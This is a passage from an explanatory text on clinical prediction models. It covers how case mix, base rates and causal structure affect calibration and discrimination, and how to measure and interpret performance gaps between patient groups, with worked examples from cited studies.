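A low ceiling can also come from poor records rather than similar patients. Suppose that patients in D have the same 10% and 50% risks as those in C, but staff record the deciding risk factor wrongly for three in eight patients, at random. Of the patients recorded as having the risk factor, five in eight have a 50% risk and three in eight have a 10% risk, an average of 35%. The average for those recorded as not having it is 25%. The model would be well calibrated with an AUROC of 0.56, as before. Better records would improve predictions for these patients,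 but not for a group whose risks really are 25% and 35%.

### Error rates at a fixed threshold

The spread of risk also affects sensitivity and specificity. The table shows both for three possible treatment thresholds.

| Threshold | C, sensitivity | C, specificity | D, sensitivity | D, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 83% | 64% | 58% | 54% |
| 40% | 83% | 64% | 0% | 100% |

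All three thresholds lie between the two risk levels in C, so the figures for C do not change. D's patients have similar risks, so a small change in the threshold can put all of them on the same side of it. An auditor who compared only sensitivity would conclude that the model favours D at a threshold of 20% and disadvantages it at 40%, although every predicted risk is correct. At 30%, PPV also differs between the groups, at 50% in C and 35% in D.

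Because the base rates are equal, the proofs in the previous section do not rule out equal error rates here. But to match C's sensitivity, which is 83% at the 30% threshold, doctors would have to treat 300 patients in D whose risk is only 25%, and 225 of them would not have the outcome.

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six academic hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The models predict whether the cancer will return within five years, which can help doctors decide whether to give chemotherapy. A model trained in Graz was well calibrated for Cleveland Clinic patients who had surgery alone, but its predictions for them were close together, nearly all between 20% and 45%. Following it would have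 been hardly better than giving everyone chemotherapy.

### Inputs that cause the outcome and inputs that result from it

Van Amsterdam uses the direction of cause and effect to work out whether a change in case mix alters calibration or discrimination. Age and diabetes contribute to later heart attacks, so a model that estimates heart attack risk from them predicts an effect from its causes, as most prognostic models do. A model that detects a stroke on a brain scan infers a cause from its effects, as many diagnostic models do. As defined earlier, a change in case mix alters how common the causes are but not the process that turns causes into effects.

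With this definition, a model that predicts from causes keeps its calibration but not its discrimination. The proof starts from the model's error for patients with characteristics x, which is the gap between their predicted and true risk. The overall calibration error is the average of these gaps across all patients. If the model is perfectly calibrated for every kind of patient in the training data, every gap is zero, so the average stays at zero whatever the mix. This holds only if the new setting has no kinds of patients that were absent from the training data.

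Suppose a general practice has the same two kinds of patients as group C, but 90% of them have the 10% risk. Its base rate is 14%, and its AUROC is 0.65 instead of group C's 0.74, even though every predicted risk is still correct.

The guarantee holds only for perfect models. If a model predicted 60% for the patients whose true risk is 50%, its average error would be 5 percentage points in group C and 1 point in the general practice, only because these patients make up a larger share of group C.

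When a model predicts a disease from its effects, such as symptoms, label shift means that the disease becomes more common but the distribution of symptoms stays the same among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Sensitivity depends only on the scores of patients with the disease, and specificity only on the scores of patients without it, so both stay the same at every threshold, as does the AUROC. Calibration fails because the same symptoms now imply a higher risk. The log-odds correction from the previous section restores calibration.

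Van Amsterdam illustrated both results with a simulation of screening, general practice and hospital care. In the prognostic version, risks averaged 9% in screening and 33% in the other two settings, but were more spread out in general practice than in hospital. The formula above gives AUROCs of 0.70 for screening, 0.65 for general practice and 0.61 for hospital care. A model trained in any of the three settings remained well calibrated in the others.

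In the diagnostic version, the disease affects 20% of people in screening, 33% in general practice and 50% in hospital. The model's only input is a measurement that averages one standard deviation higher in sick people than in healthy ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 in all three settings. A measurement halfway between the two averages is equally likely in sick and healthy people, so the patient's true risk equals the base rate. A model trained on screening data would predict 20% for such a patient in hospital, where the true risk is 50%.

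This affects how to interpret external validation, which means testing a model on patients from another setting. According to van Amsterdam, if calibration and discrimination both hold up, the settings did not differ in any way that matters. If one changes and the other holds, that is better evidence that the model will work in other settings. There are exceptions, because two changes in the distribution of risk can cancel out and leave the AUROC of a prognostic model unchanged.

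Van Amsterdam tested the theory on a published review of cardiovascular models. The data included 1,170 external validations of 342 models, with an AUROC reported for both the original study and the validation. The test used the relative change in AUROC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 counts as a loss of one third. If the theory is right, this change should vary more among prognostic models than among diagnostic ones. Its variance was 8.2 times as large among the prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

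The result agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models, so a few unusual results could have changed the ratio considerably. Other differences between the two sets of studies, such as the number of patients, could also affect the variance. The review contained no usable figures on calibration, so it could not test the prediction that prognostic models stay calibrated.

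### Four causal graphs for differences between groups

Pfohl and colleagues apply similar reasoning to groups within one population. They draw a graph for each way groups can differ, with arrows from causes to effects. Two of the graphs describe models that predict an outcome from its causes, and two describe models that predict it from its effects.

| Graph | Direction of cause | What differs between groups | What is the same |
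|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Characteristics → outcome | Patient characteristics | Risk for given characteristics |
| Outcome shift | Characteristics → outcome | Risk for given characteristics | Patient characteristics |
| Label shift | Outcome → characteristics | Base rate | Characteristics for a given outcome |
| Presentation shift | Outcome → characteristics | Characteristics for a given outcome | Base rate |

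Presentation shift, the only new term, occurs when, for example, a disease is equally common in men and women but causes different symptoms. Pfohl and colleagues also consider combinations, such as groups that differ both in their characteristics and in their risk given those characteristics. Each graph includes unmeasured factors, such as certain living conditions, that are more common in one group than in another, rather than treating group membership itself as a cause.

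A performance measure summarises the scores and outcomes of a group's patients. Performance is guaranteed to be equal if each combination of score and outcome makes up the same proportion of patients in every group. None of the graphs implies that this condition holds, even for the best possible model, with or without group membership as an input. Two groups can still have the same value on a particular measure by coincidence.

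In their simulation of presentation shift, both groups have a base rate of 50% and the model has a single input. In one group, the average value of this input differs by one standard deviation between patients with and without the outcome. In the other group, it differs by two. The best possible AUROCs are therefore 0.76 and 0.92. Neither more training data nor a better algorithm would close this gap, though an additional input might.

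The best possible group-aware model is well calibrated in every group, so any remaining difference in performance between groups comes from how each group's patients are distributed across scores. Groups C and D differ in this way.

These results describe ideal models trained on unlimited data. A real model may fit a small group badly, which also produces an accuracy gap. Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison, described in the next section, to find out which differences between groups account for a gap. They caution that the comparison cannot always distinguish a poor fit from a difference in the patients.

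### When adding group membership helps

Adding group membership to a model helps when patients with the same recorded characteristics have different risks in different groups, as happens under label, outcome and presentation shift. In the outcome-shift simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, the same input raises the risk in one group and lowers it in the other. At one input value, the risks are 29% and 88%. A group-blind model would predict 58% for everyone with that value, while a model that includes group membership could predict each group's risk separately. Most clinical examples are less extreme.

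Group membership does not improve predictions under covariate shift, because the other inputs already determine the risk. For instance, if a model correctly predicts a 35% risk for a patient, adding the patient's membership in D leaves the correct prediction at 35%. Membership also adds little when the other inputs predict the group almost perfectly.

Under label shift, the log-odds correction can improve only calibration, because it keeps the ranking of patients within each group the same and so does not change the group's AUROC.

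The simulations used 50,000 training cases for each type of shift. Group-aware models had a lower log loss, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, except under covariate shift or when the other inputs already identified the group. Sensitivity and specificity did not always improve, and often one rose while the other fell.

Pfohl and colleagues also used non-clinical data from California census survey records. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly all groups, but made little difference to predictions of who earned more than $50,000. The income model that did not use race or ethnicity was poorly calibrated for a small group labelled "Other". Adding them as inputs did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the group may have been too small for the shared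 model to learn its pattern.

### What each pattern predicts

The table combines these results with those on base rates. It applies to a group-blind model, trained on plenty of data from both groups, that makes the best possible use of its inputs.

| Pattern | Calibration within groups | AUROC within groups | PPV at a fixed threshold | Effect of adding group membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Correct in both | Differs with the spread of risk and the base rate | Equals the average risk of flagged patients, so it can differ | None |
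| Label shift | Risk too high in the group with the lower base rate, too low in the other | Equal | Lower in the group with the lower base rate | Corrects calibration, leaves each group's AUROC unchanged |
| Outcome shift | Wrong where a group's risks differ from the average | Usually differs | Higher in the group whose flagged patients have the higher risk | Corrects calibration, can raise AUROC |
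| Presentation shift | Wrong where a group's risks differ from the average | Usually differs | Usually differs, despite equal base rates | Corrects calibration, can raise AUROC |

The previous section's two main examples use the same pair of base rates, higher in group A than in group B, but show opposite patterns. The diagnostic test, a case of label shift, has the same AUROC in both groups but a lower PPV in B. In the heart-attack example, a case of covariate shift, the risk factor has the same PPV in both groups, but its AUROC is 0.73 in A and 0.78 in B. Its sensitivity is 96% in A and 64% in B, because most people in B lack the risk factor and together account for a third of the cases despite their low individual risk.

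### Where the idealised graphs fail

Actual groups rarely differ in only one of these ways. For prognosis, the main difficulty is that models include only some of the causes. Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) illustrate this in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* with Alzheimer's disease and a gene variant, the APOE ε4 allele. In their simplified account, a person develops the disease if certain necessary causes are present together with either the variant or some alternative cause. The variant's PPV is then the share of people who have the necessary causes. If these causes are more common in a second population, carriers there have a higher risk, although the genetic test is the same.

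Sadatsafavi and colleagues give a numerical example in which the base rate is 10.9% in the first population and 17.6% in the second, because all three kinds of cause are more common there. The risk for carriers rises from 30% to 40%. Using the original risk unchanged would underestimate it by 10 points, while the standard correction for the base rate gives 43%, which is slightly too high. They propose raising the odds of every cause by the same factor until the base rate matches, which gives 38%. They also simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each of several scenarios and found no method that was always best.

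The data on liver surgery suggest that such shifts can be large. Among patients who had surgery alone, cancer returned within five years in 78% at Johns Hopkins and 38% in Graz. A model trained at Johns Hopkins had an average calibration error of less than 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was similarly common, but almost 35 points in Graz. The seven characteristics in the model, including the number and size of the tumours, evidently accounted for little of the 40-point difference in recurrence.

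Bertsimas and colleagues mention differences in care and unmeasured factors such as genetic alterations as possible causes. Under pure covariate shift, a perfect model would have stayed calibrated in Graz. But this model was trained on only 157 patients, so some of the error may come from poor estimates rather than a real difference between the hospitals.

Many models also mix causes and effects. A diagnostic model might combine age, which contributes to a disease, with fever, which results from it, and then neither calibration nor discrimination has to remain stable. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who need either calibration or discrimination to be stable could use mostly causes or mostly effects. However, leaving out useful inputs narrows the spread of predicted risks and lowers the AUROC. Some inputs are neither causes nor effects of the disease. Yellow fingers, for example, predict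 lung cancer because smoking leads to both, so a change in how many people smoke can alter both calibration and discrimination.

The spectrum effect is the main problem for diagnosis. Many diseases are a matter of degree, so sick patients can differ between settings, contrary to the label shift assumption. Diabetes, for example, starts at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L, and a test with measurement error will most often misclassify people close to that limit. Where diabetes is rare, a larger share of those who have it are just above the limit, which lowers sensitivity, and a larger share of healthy people are far below it, which raises specificity.

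In simulations reported in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30% with the base rate. Even at the same base rate, they varied with how the measured trait was distributed. With 20% of people affected, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when the trait followed a single bell curve, compared with 98% and 99% when sick and healthy people formed two separate clusters.

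In a hypothetical example from the same article, a study compares hospital patients who have a bacterial infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and finds that a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In general practice, where 10% of patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, these figures give a PPV of 78%. A study in the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which give a PPV of only 50%. A general practitioner who adjusted the first study's results only for the base rate would therefore be too confident in a positive result.

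Other illnesses can also change a test's accuracy. B-type natriuretic peptide rises in heart failure, but also in kidney failure, so the test will produce more false positives in a group with more kidney disease.

It is less clear how often such effects occur. The review of 23 meta-analyses mentioned in the previous section, *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013), found a statistically significant link between accuracy and the base rate in 8 of them, and no consistent trend in sensitivity.

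A stable AUROC can hide two changes that cancel out. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a scenario in which the new patients are more varied, which raises the AUROC, while the model's inputs have weaker effects on the outcome, which lowers it. A statistical test based on the change in AUROC wrongly indicated that the two populations were alike. Researchers can separate the two influences by calculating the AUROC that the model would have in the new patients if it were correct for them. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* uses such a figure to gauge the effect of case mix on a model for patients with a brain haemorrhage.

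## How performance gaps between groups are measured

Disaggregated evaluation means calculating a model's performance separately for each patient group. Even the best possible model can perform better for some groups than others, so an auditor has to know which differences between groups affect each measure.

### One model, ten measures

The diagnostic test from the section on outcome rates provides an example. Groups A and B have base rates of 20% and 5%, and developers train a group-blind model on a sample that is 90% A. The model predicts a risk of 64% after a positive test and 4.8% after a negative one. The table shows its results for 1,000 new patients from each group if doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Here r is a patient's predicted risk, y is 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise, N is the number of patients, t is the treatment threshold, and TP,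 FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Share of pairs with and without the outcome in the right order (ties count half) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | 67% | 30% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | Observed cases / sum of all r | 1.05 | 0.39 |
| Calibration intercept | a in: logit P(y = 1) = a + logit r | +0.10 | −1.46 |
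| Calibration slope | b in: logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit r | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated calibration index | Average absolute distance between r and the observed rate at that r | 0.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Net benefit | TP/N − FP/N × t/(1 − t) | 0.080 | −0.055 |
| AUPRC | Average PPV as the threshold falls, weighted by the gain in sensitivity | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | Average of (r − y)² | 0.091 | 0.056 |

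The model ranks patients equally well in groups A and B and detects the same share of sick patients in each. But it predicts more than twice as many cases in B as occur, and treating B patients based on its predictions does more harm than good. Its Brier score is nevertheless lower in B, which would suggest that it performs better there.

### AUROC within and across groups

The AUROC within a group shows how well the model ranks that group's patients against each other, but it also depends on how much their risks vary. The overall AUROC includes comparisons between patients from different groups, so it can be higher than the AUROC in every group.

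Suppose the hospital corrects the predictions for each group's base rate, so that a positive test gives a predicted risk of 67% in group A and 30% in group B. The AUROC within each group is still 0.85. Across groups, a sick patient from A outranks a healthy patient from B in 98% of pairs, while a sick patient from B outranks a healthy patient from A in 72%. With 1,000 patients per group, the overall AUROC is 0.89. An auditor who compared each group's AUROC with the overall figure would conclude that the model was worse than average for both groups. The cross-group figures matter most when patients from both groups compete for the same places.

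*Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) reports results for seven patient groups from a model that estimates the risk of an unplanned cardiac admission or death within two years of a visit to the cardiology clinics at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital. The table shows four of the groups.

| Group | Visits | Event rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score |
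|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease | 6,430 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Heart failure | 47,249 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Age 70 or over | 69,003 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Hypertension | 54,953 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| All patients | 199,961 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

All seven groups have a lower AUROC than patients overall, and all seven have an above-average event rate. The overall AUROC includes many easy comparisons, such as between a patient with heart failure who died and a younger, healthier patient who survived. The model may also be better at ranking healthier patients among themselves. Results for patients without each condition would help separate these explanations, but the published table doesn't include them.

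### Sensitivity and PPV at the deployed threshold

A hospital can use sensitivity to see how many of a group's sick patients the model finds, and a clinician can use PPV to judge how far to trust an alert. Both depend on the threshold, so an auditor should use the hospital's own. Some analysts instead choose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats missed cases and false alarms as equally important, which is rarely true in medicine, and implies that the best threshold is the base rate. Choosing a separate threshold for each group this way would give 20% in group A and 5% in group B, and the results would describe a policy the hospital does not follow.

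Error rates can also get worse when a model improves. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women. The predicted risks became more accurate and sensitivity rose, but specificity and positive predictive value fell. Reports of a group's error rates therefore need to include a measure of calibration.

### Measures of calibration

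An observed-to-expected ratio below 1 means that the model overestimates risk, but the direction is easy to confuse. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses it in the methods section, although it interprets the ratio correctly in the results.

Harris and colleagues fitted their model to 6,940 adults and reported a ratio of 1.00 between predicted and observed totals for Black, White, female and male patients, which they took as support for equitable performance. The model was an ordinary logistic regression with sex and Black race as inputs, and this method always makes the two totals match for such inputs in the data used to fit it. The ratios for Black patients, women and men therefore had to be 1.00, and the ratio for White patients had to be close to 1.00 because they made up most of the remaining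 patients. Testing calibration in these groups requires data from other patients.

The calibration intercept is the shift in log-odds that makes the predicted number of events match the observed number. For group B it equals the earlier base-rate correction of −1.46. Intercepts are hard to compare between groups because their effect on risk depends on the starting risk. An intercept of 0.5 raises a 5% risk to 8% but a 50% risk to 62%.

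The calibration slope shows whether predictions are spread correctly. With a slope below 1, high predictions are too high and low ones are too low. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93, so its predictions were too low on average but had about the right spread. The slope estimate is very imprecise in a group whose patients have similar risks. The intercept and slope can also miss errors that cancel out, such as overestimates at both ends of the scale and underestimates in the middle.

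The integrated calibration index (ICI) detects these errors because it averages their absolute size, but it does not show their direction, and chance makes it larger in small groups. In the study by Harris and colleagues, the ICI was 0.036 for the 261 patients who used both drugs, compared with 0.011 and 0.009 for the two larger groups who used only one. If the average risk is 30%, even a perfectly calibrated model's prediction would typically differ from the observed rate by 2.3 percentage points in a group of 261, and by 0.5 points in a group of 5,604, the number who used only cocaine. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a calibration plot with confidence intervals as the main tool. They advise against significance tests because researchers can mistake a non-significant result in a small sample for good calibration.

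Treatment can distort all four measures. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with high scores, fewer of them have the outcome and the model appears to overestimate risk. A group that receives more treatment will then seem worse calibrated. Neher and Wolfson compare predictions with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment. They combine a model of outcomes in untreated patients with a model of who receives treatment, and the estimate is sound if either model is correct. The estimate cannot account for reasons for treatment that are missing from the records.

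### Net benefit

Net benefit measures whether acting on a model's predictions does more good than harm. It weighs the two using the risk threshold above which patients are treated. At a threshold of 10%, the benefit of one correct treatment equals the harm of nine unnecessary ones. ADNEX flagged 414 malignant and 164 benign tumours among the 894 women, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894 = 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no additional unnecessary surgery.

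A model is useful in a group if it has a higher net benefit there than either treating everyone or treating no one. In group B, the model's net benefit is −0.055, which is worse than the zero from treating no one.

Comparing net benefit between groups is misleading, because its maximum is the group's base rate. It can reach 0.20 in A but only 0.05 in B. A policy of treating no one scores zero in every group, although it harms the group with more disease far more. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the group's base rate p and the effectiveness of the treatment, λ:

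subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

A score of 1 means that nobody in the group bears the burden of the disease, and 0 means that everyone has it and nobody receives treatment. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using records of 477,558 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research database. Doctors would refer people with a risk of at least 15% to a lifestyle programme that reduces new cases by 58%, so λ is 0.58. The table gives the results per 10,000 people for a model that includes ethnicity.

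| Group | No one referred | Model used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

A model that left out ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian participants, and its benefit to them was 32 points lower (95% confidence interval 16 to 49). These figures are based on the assumption that the programme works equally well in every ethnic group.

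### Two measures that move with the base rate

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how it depends on the base rate p:

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [false positive rate / share of patients flagged]

The average is over thresholds set at the score of each patient with the outcome. A model that ranks patients at random flags patients without the outcome at the same rate as all patients, so the ratio of the two rates is 1 and the AUPRC equals the base rate. In the Amsterdam data, random ranking would score 0.42 for patients with severe kidney disease and 0.17 for all patients. The model's higher AUPRC for patients with kidney disease, 0.64 against 0.42 for all patients, does not show that it works better for them.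 Its AUROC is lower for them, at 0.74 against 0.77.

The Brier score also varies with the event rate. A model that gives every patient the base rate p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for patients with severe kidney disease and 0.14 for all patients. The model being evaluated scored 0.20 and 0.12, both better (lower) than these baselines. Selder and colleagues caution that the differences between groups largely reflect event rates and do not indicate poor calibration.

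A common adjustment, the scaled Brier score, is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the score from predicting the base rate. It is about 0.18 for severe kidney disease and 0.15 for all patients. The adjustment is incomplete, since in the example with groups A and B, perfectly calibrated predictions from the same test have a scaled Brier score of 0.43 in A and 0.20 in B. These measures are useful for comparing two models on the same group of patients.

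Using AUPRC can also affect which model developers choose. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made the change that most improved the chosen measure. Optimising overall AUPRC improved the model mainly for the group with the higher base rate, and in one version the other group's AUROC fell, whereas optimising overall AUROC improved both groups together. On four real datasets, they found the same tendency where base rates differed strongly between groups and mixed results elsewhere. Selder and colleagues tuned their model on a combination of AUROC and AUPRC, which could have favoured high-risk patients, though their results cannot show whether it did.

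### Sample size and uncertainty

The precision of a group's sensitivity depends on its number of patients with the outcome. The 95% interval is approximately

s ± 1.96 × √[s(1 − s) / number of events]

The precision of a group's sensitivity estimate depends on how many of its patients had the event. A group of 800 patients with a base rate of 5% has only 40 events, so an estimated sensitivity of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.75. With 400 events, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.65.

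The estimated difference in sensitivity between two groups is less certain than the estimate for either group. If the true sensitivities are 0.60 and 0.70, a study with 40 events in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 15% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, the study would need about 350 events per group, or 7,000 patients per group at a base rate of 5%. A non-significant difference between small groups is therefore weak evidence that the model is equally sensitive in both.

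Comparing two groups' confidence intervals by eye is unreliable because the intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. Harris and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.712 for Black patients and 0.689 for White patients, and noted that the intervals overlapped substantially. The difference of 0.023 has an interval of about −0.01 to 0.05, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a moderate one.

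When a measure has no simple formula for its confidence interval, researchers use the bootstrap. They draw patients at random from the test data with replacement, recalculate the difference between the groups, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval. *One Size Fits None* (2025) applied the bootstrap to mortality prediction with 1,000 repetitions and found wide intervals for many of the smaller groups. These intervals were for AUPRC, which depends on the death rate, so even a difference between groups that was not due to chance could reflect their different death rates.

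Repeated records add to the uncertainty. The Amsterdam data include almost six visits per patient before exclusions. If all 6,430 visits in the kidney disease group came from different patients, the AUROC of 0.74 would have a confidence interval of about 0.73 to 0.75. The true interval is wider because visits by the same patient are similar. A bootstrap should therefore resample patients, with all their visits.

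### Many comparisons and broad categories

An audit of 12 groups on five measures makes 60 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, about three will appear significant even if the model performs equally for everyone. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. It also makes real gaps harder to find, so an auditor should name the few most important comparisons in advance. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that audits report statistical power and the adjustment for multiple comparisons along with the estimates. That study looked for patient groups in which models disagree and found its strongest adequately powered signal in a broad group of patients with cardiac diagnoses. Results for smaller combinations were less certain.

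Broad categories give more precise figures but can hide differences within them. If half of the sick patients in a racial category belong to a population where sensitivity is 80% and half to one where it is 40%, the category's sensitivity is 60%, which is wrong for both. In their census analysis, Pfohl and colleagues combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people into a group called "Other", which had 8,910 members in one of the datasets. A result for this group is weak evidence about any one of these populations.

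Some patients are left out of comparisons between groups. Harris and colleagues assessed their model separately for Black and White patients but not for the 38 Asian patients, the 83 with more than one race or the 267 whose race was other or unknown. Estimates for groups this small would have been very imprecise. Combining data from several hospitals or years would help if the records contain these more detailed racial categories.

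### Gap or worst group

Summaries of performance across many groups usually report either the gap between the best and worst groups or the performance of the worst group alone. The gap measures inequality directly, but a model can narrow it by getting worse for the best-served group. In the diabetes study, referring a random 5% of people narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants by 25 points per 10,000, but left both groups worse off than if no one had been referred. Worst-group performance avoids this problem because it improves only if the worst-off group gains.

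Chance affects both summaries. If a model's true sensitivity is 0.60 in all ten groups, with 40 events per group, the best and worst groups will on average appear to differ by about 24 percentage points, and the worst will appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.48. The worst group in a table is often one of the smallest, because estimates from small groups vary more by chance. It may also have a low ceiling, like group D in the previous section.

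When resources are limited, the worst-off group can sometimes gain with little loss to others. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied lung cancer screening in which at most 3% of people could be scanned. Subgroup net benefit for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000 depending on the risk thresholds set for different areas, while net benefit for the whole population varied by only 0.8. Readers can judge such choices if a table reports every group's result alongside the summary.

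### Weighted evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to find out which difference between groups accounts for a performance gap. It has five steps.

1. Choose what to match on: patient characteristics, outcomes or the model's scores.
2. Train a second model to estimate, from the chosen information, the probability that a patient belongs to the group in question.
3. Give every patient in the whole population a weight equal to this probability. The weighted population then has the same distribution of the chosen information as the group.
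4. Calculate the performance measure in the weighted population.
5. Subtract the result from the group's own figure, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

In the earlier heart-attack example, the risk is 32% for people with the risk factor and 2% for people without it in both groups, but 60% of A and only 10% of B have the risk factor. If doctors treat everyone with the risk factor, sensitivity is 90% in a population with equal numbers from A and B, but 64% in B. To match the share of people in B who have the risk factor, each person with it receives a weight of 1/7 and each person without it a weight of 9/13. In the weighted population, 10% have the risk factor and sensitivity is 64%, the same as in B, so the distribution of the risk factor explains the whole gap.

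In the diagnostic example, PPV is 53% in the whole population and 30% in group B. Matching the whole population to B on the test result leaves its PPV at 53%, and the gap remains because a positive test means a different risk in B. Matching on the outcome instead lowers the population's PPV to 30%, which suggests that the difference in base rates explains the gap.

| Matching on | What a remaining difference near zero suggests |
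|---|---|
| Characteristics | Patients with the same records have the same risk in the group as elsewhere (covariate shift) |
| Outcomes | Patients with the same outcome receive similar scores in the group and elsewhere (label shift) |
| Scores | A given score corresponds to the same observed risk in the group as elsewhere |

The second row applies only to group-blind models, because a group-aware model gives different scores to similar patients from different groups.

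Pfohl and colleagues first tested the method in simulations where they knew the true cause of each gap, and it generally identified that cause. They then applied it to the two census tasks described earlier, predicting income and public health insurance. Matching on characteristics accounted for much of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups in the income task, but generally not in the insurance task. This fits the earlier finding that adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions more than the income predictions. However, the data were not clinical, and nobody knows the true causes of these gaps, so the census test shows only that the method runs on real records, not that its explanations are right.

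The method can also hide a model's poor fit. Suppose the heart-attack model predicts 12% instead of 2% for everyone without the risk factor, perhaps because developers had too few such people in their data. It then overestimates risk by 9 percentage points on average in B and by 4 in A. After matching on characteristics, the difference disappears, because the model makes the same mistake for anyone without the risk factor. The auditor might attribute the gap to B's different mix of patients, even though a better model would remove the error. Matching on scores has a similar weakness, because a model that gave everyone in a group the group's average risk could pass even though it couldn't tell patients within the group apart.

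An auditor learns little from matching on characteristics when a patient's group can almost be determined from the records. The weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group's own members, so its performance is close to the group's whatever the cause of the gap. Pfohl and colleagues advise using weighted evaluation alongside the ordinary group figures and choosing matching variables based on knowledge of how the data arose.

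### Decomposing a performance difference

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a related method that divides a change in performance between two populations into three parts. Let P be the first population and Q the second, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error in each for people with characteristics x. People can be compared only if their characteristics occur in both populations, so the method constructs a shared population S that gives most weight to characteristics common in both. The change in average error is then

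E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S, for example, is the average over the people in S.

| Part | When it is large | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| First | The second population has more of the people who were already hard to predict | Reweight the training data |
| Second | People with the same characteristics have different outcomes in the two populations | Record a missing input or collect new outcome data |
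| Third | The model does badly for people who were rare or absent in the first population | Collect data on those people |

To construct S, an analyst trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart and weights each person by the estimated probability of coming from the other population. People whose population the classifier can easily identify receive little weight.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from census data. One model, trained in West Virginia without information on education, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The second part accounted for most of the drop, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or younger. The third part accounted for most of its errors in the general population, and training on data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When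 the training data included older people but overrepresented young people, the first part was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The researchers knew the right remedy because they had created these problems themselves. A hospital that found a large second part would know only that patients with the same records have different outcomes, which could be due to a missing risk factor, different treatment or a faulty outcome record. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the first and third parts is also somewhat arbitrary. *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, a later paper by Singh, Xia and colleagues, describes a method for identifying the groups for which model performance falls most, and then the variables that explain the fall.

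### How to read a group table

The following steps suit most published tables. The row for severe kidney disease in the Amsterdam study serves as the example.

1. Count the events. The row has 2,674 events in 6,430 visits, which is plenty, though some patients appear more than once.
2. Compare the base rates and disregard measures that move with them. The event rates are 0.42 and 0.17, so the AUPRC and Brier scores say little about whether the model works better for one group.
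3. Compare the AUROC with that of patients outside the group. The table offers only the figure for all patients, which is higher than in every listed group.
4. Look for calibration within the group. Selder and colleagues checked it only for all patients together, so the model could overestimate or underestimate risk in severe kidney disease.
5. Find the error rates that matter for the intended decision. The clinic wants to identify patients who can safely wait longer between visits. The key figure is therefore the share of patients with kidney disease who are classed as low-risk but are later admitted or die, and the table does not include it.
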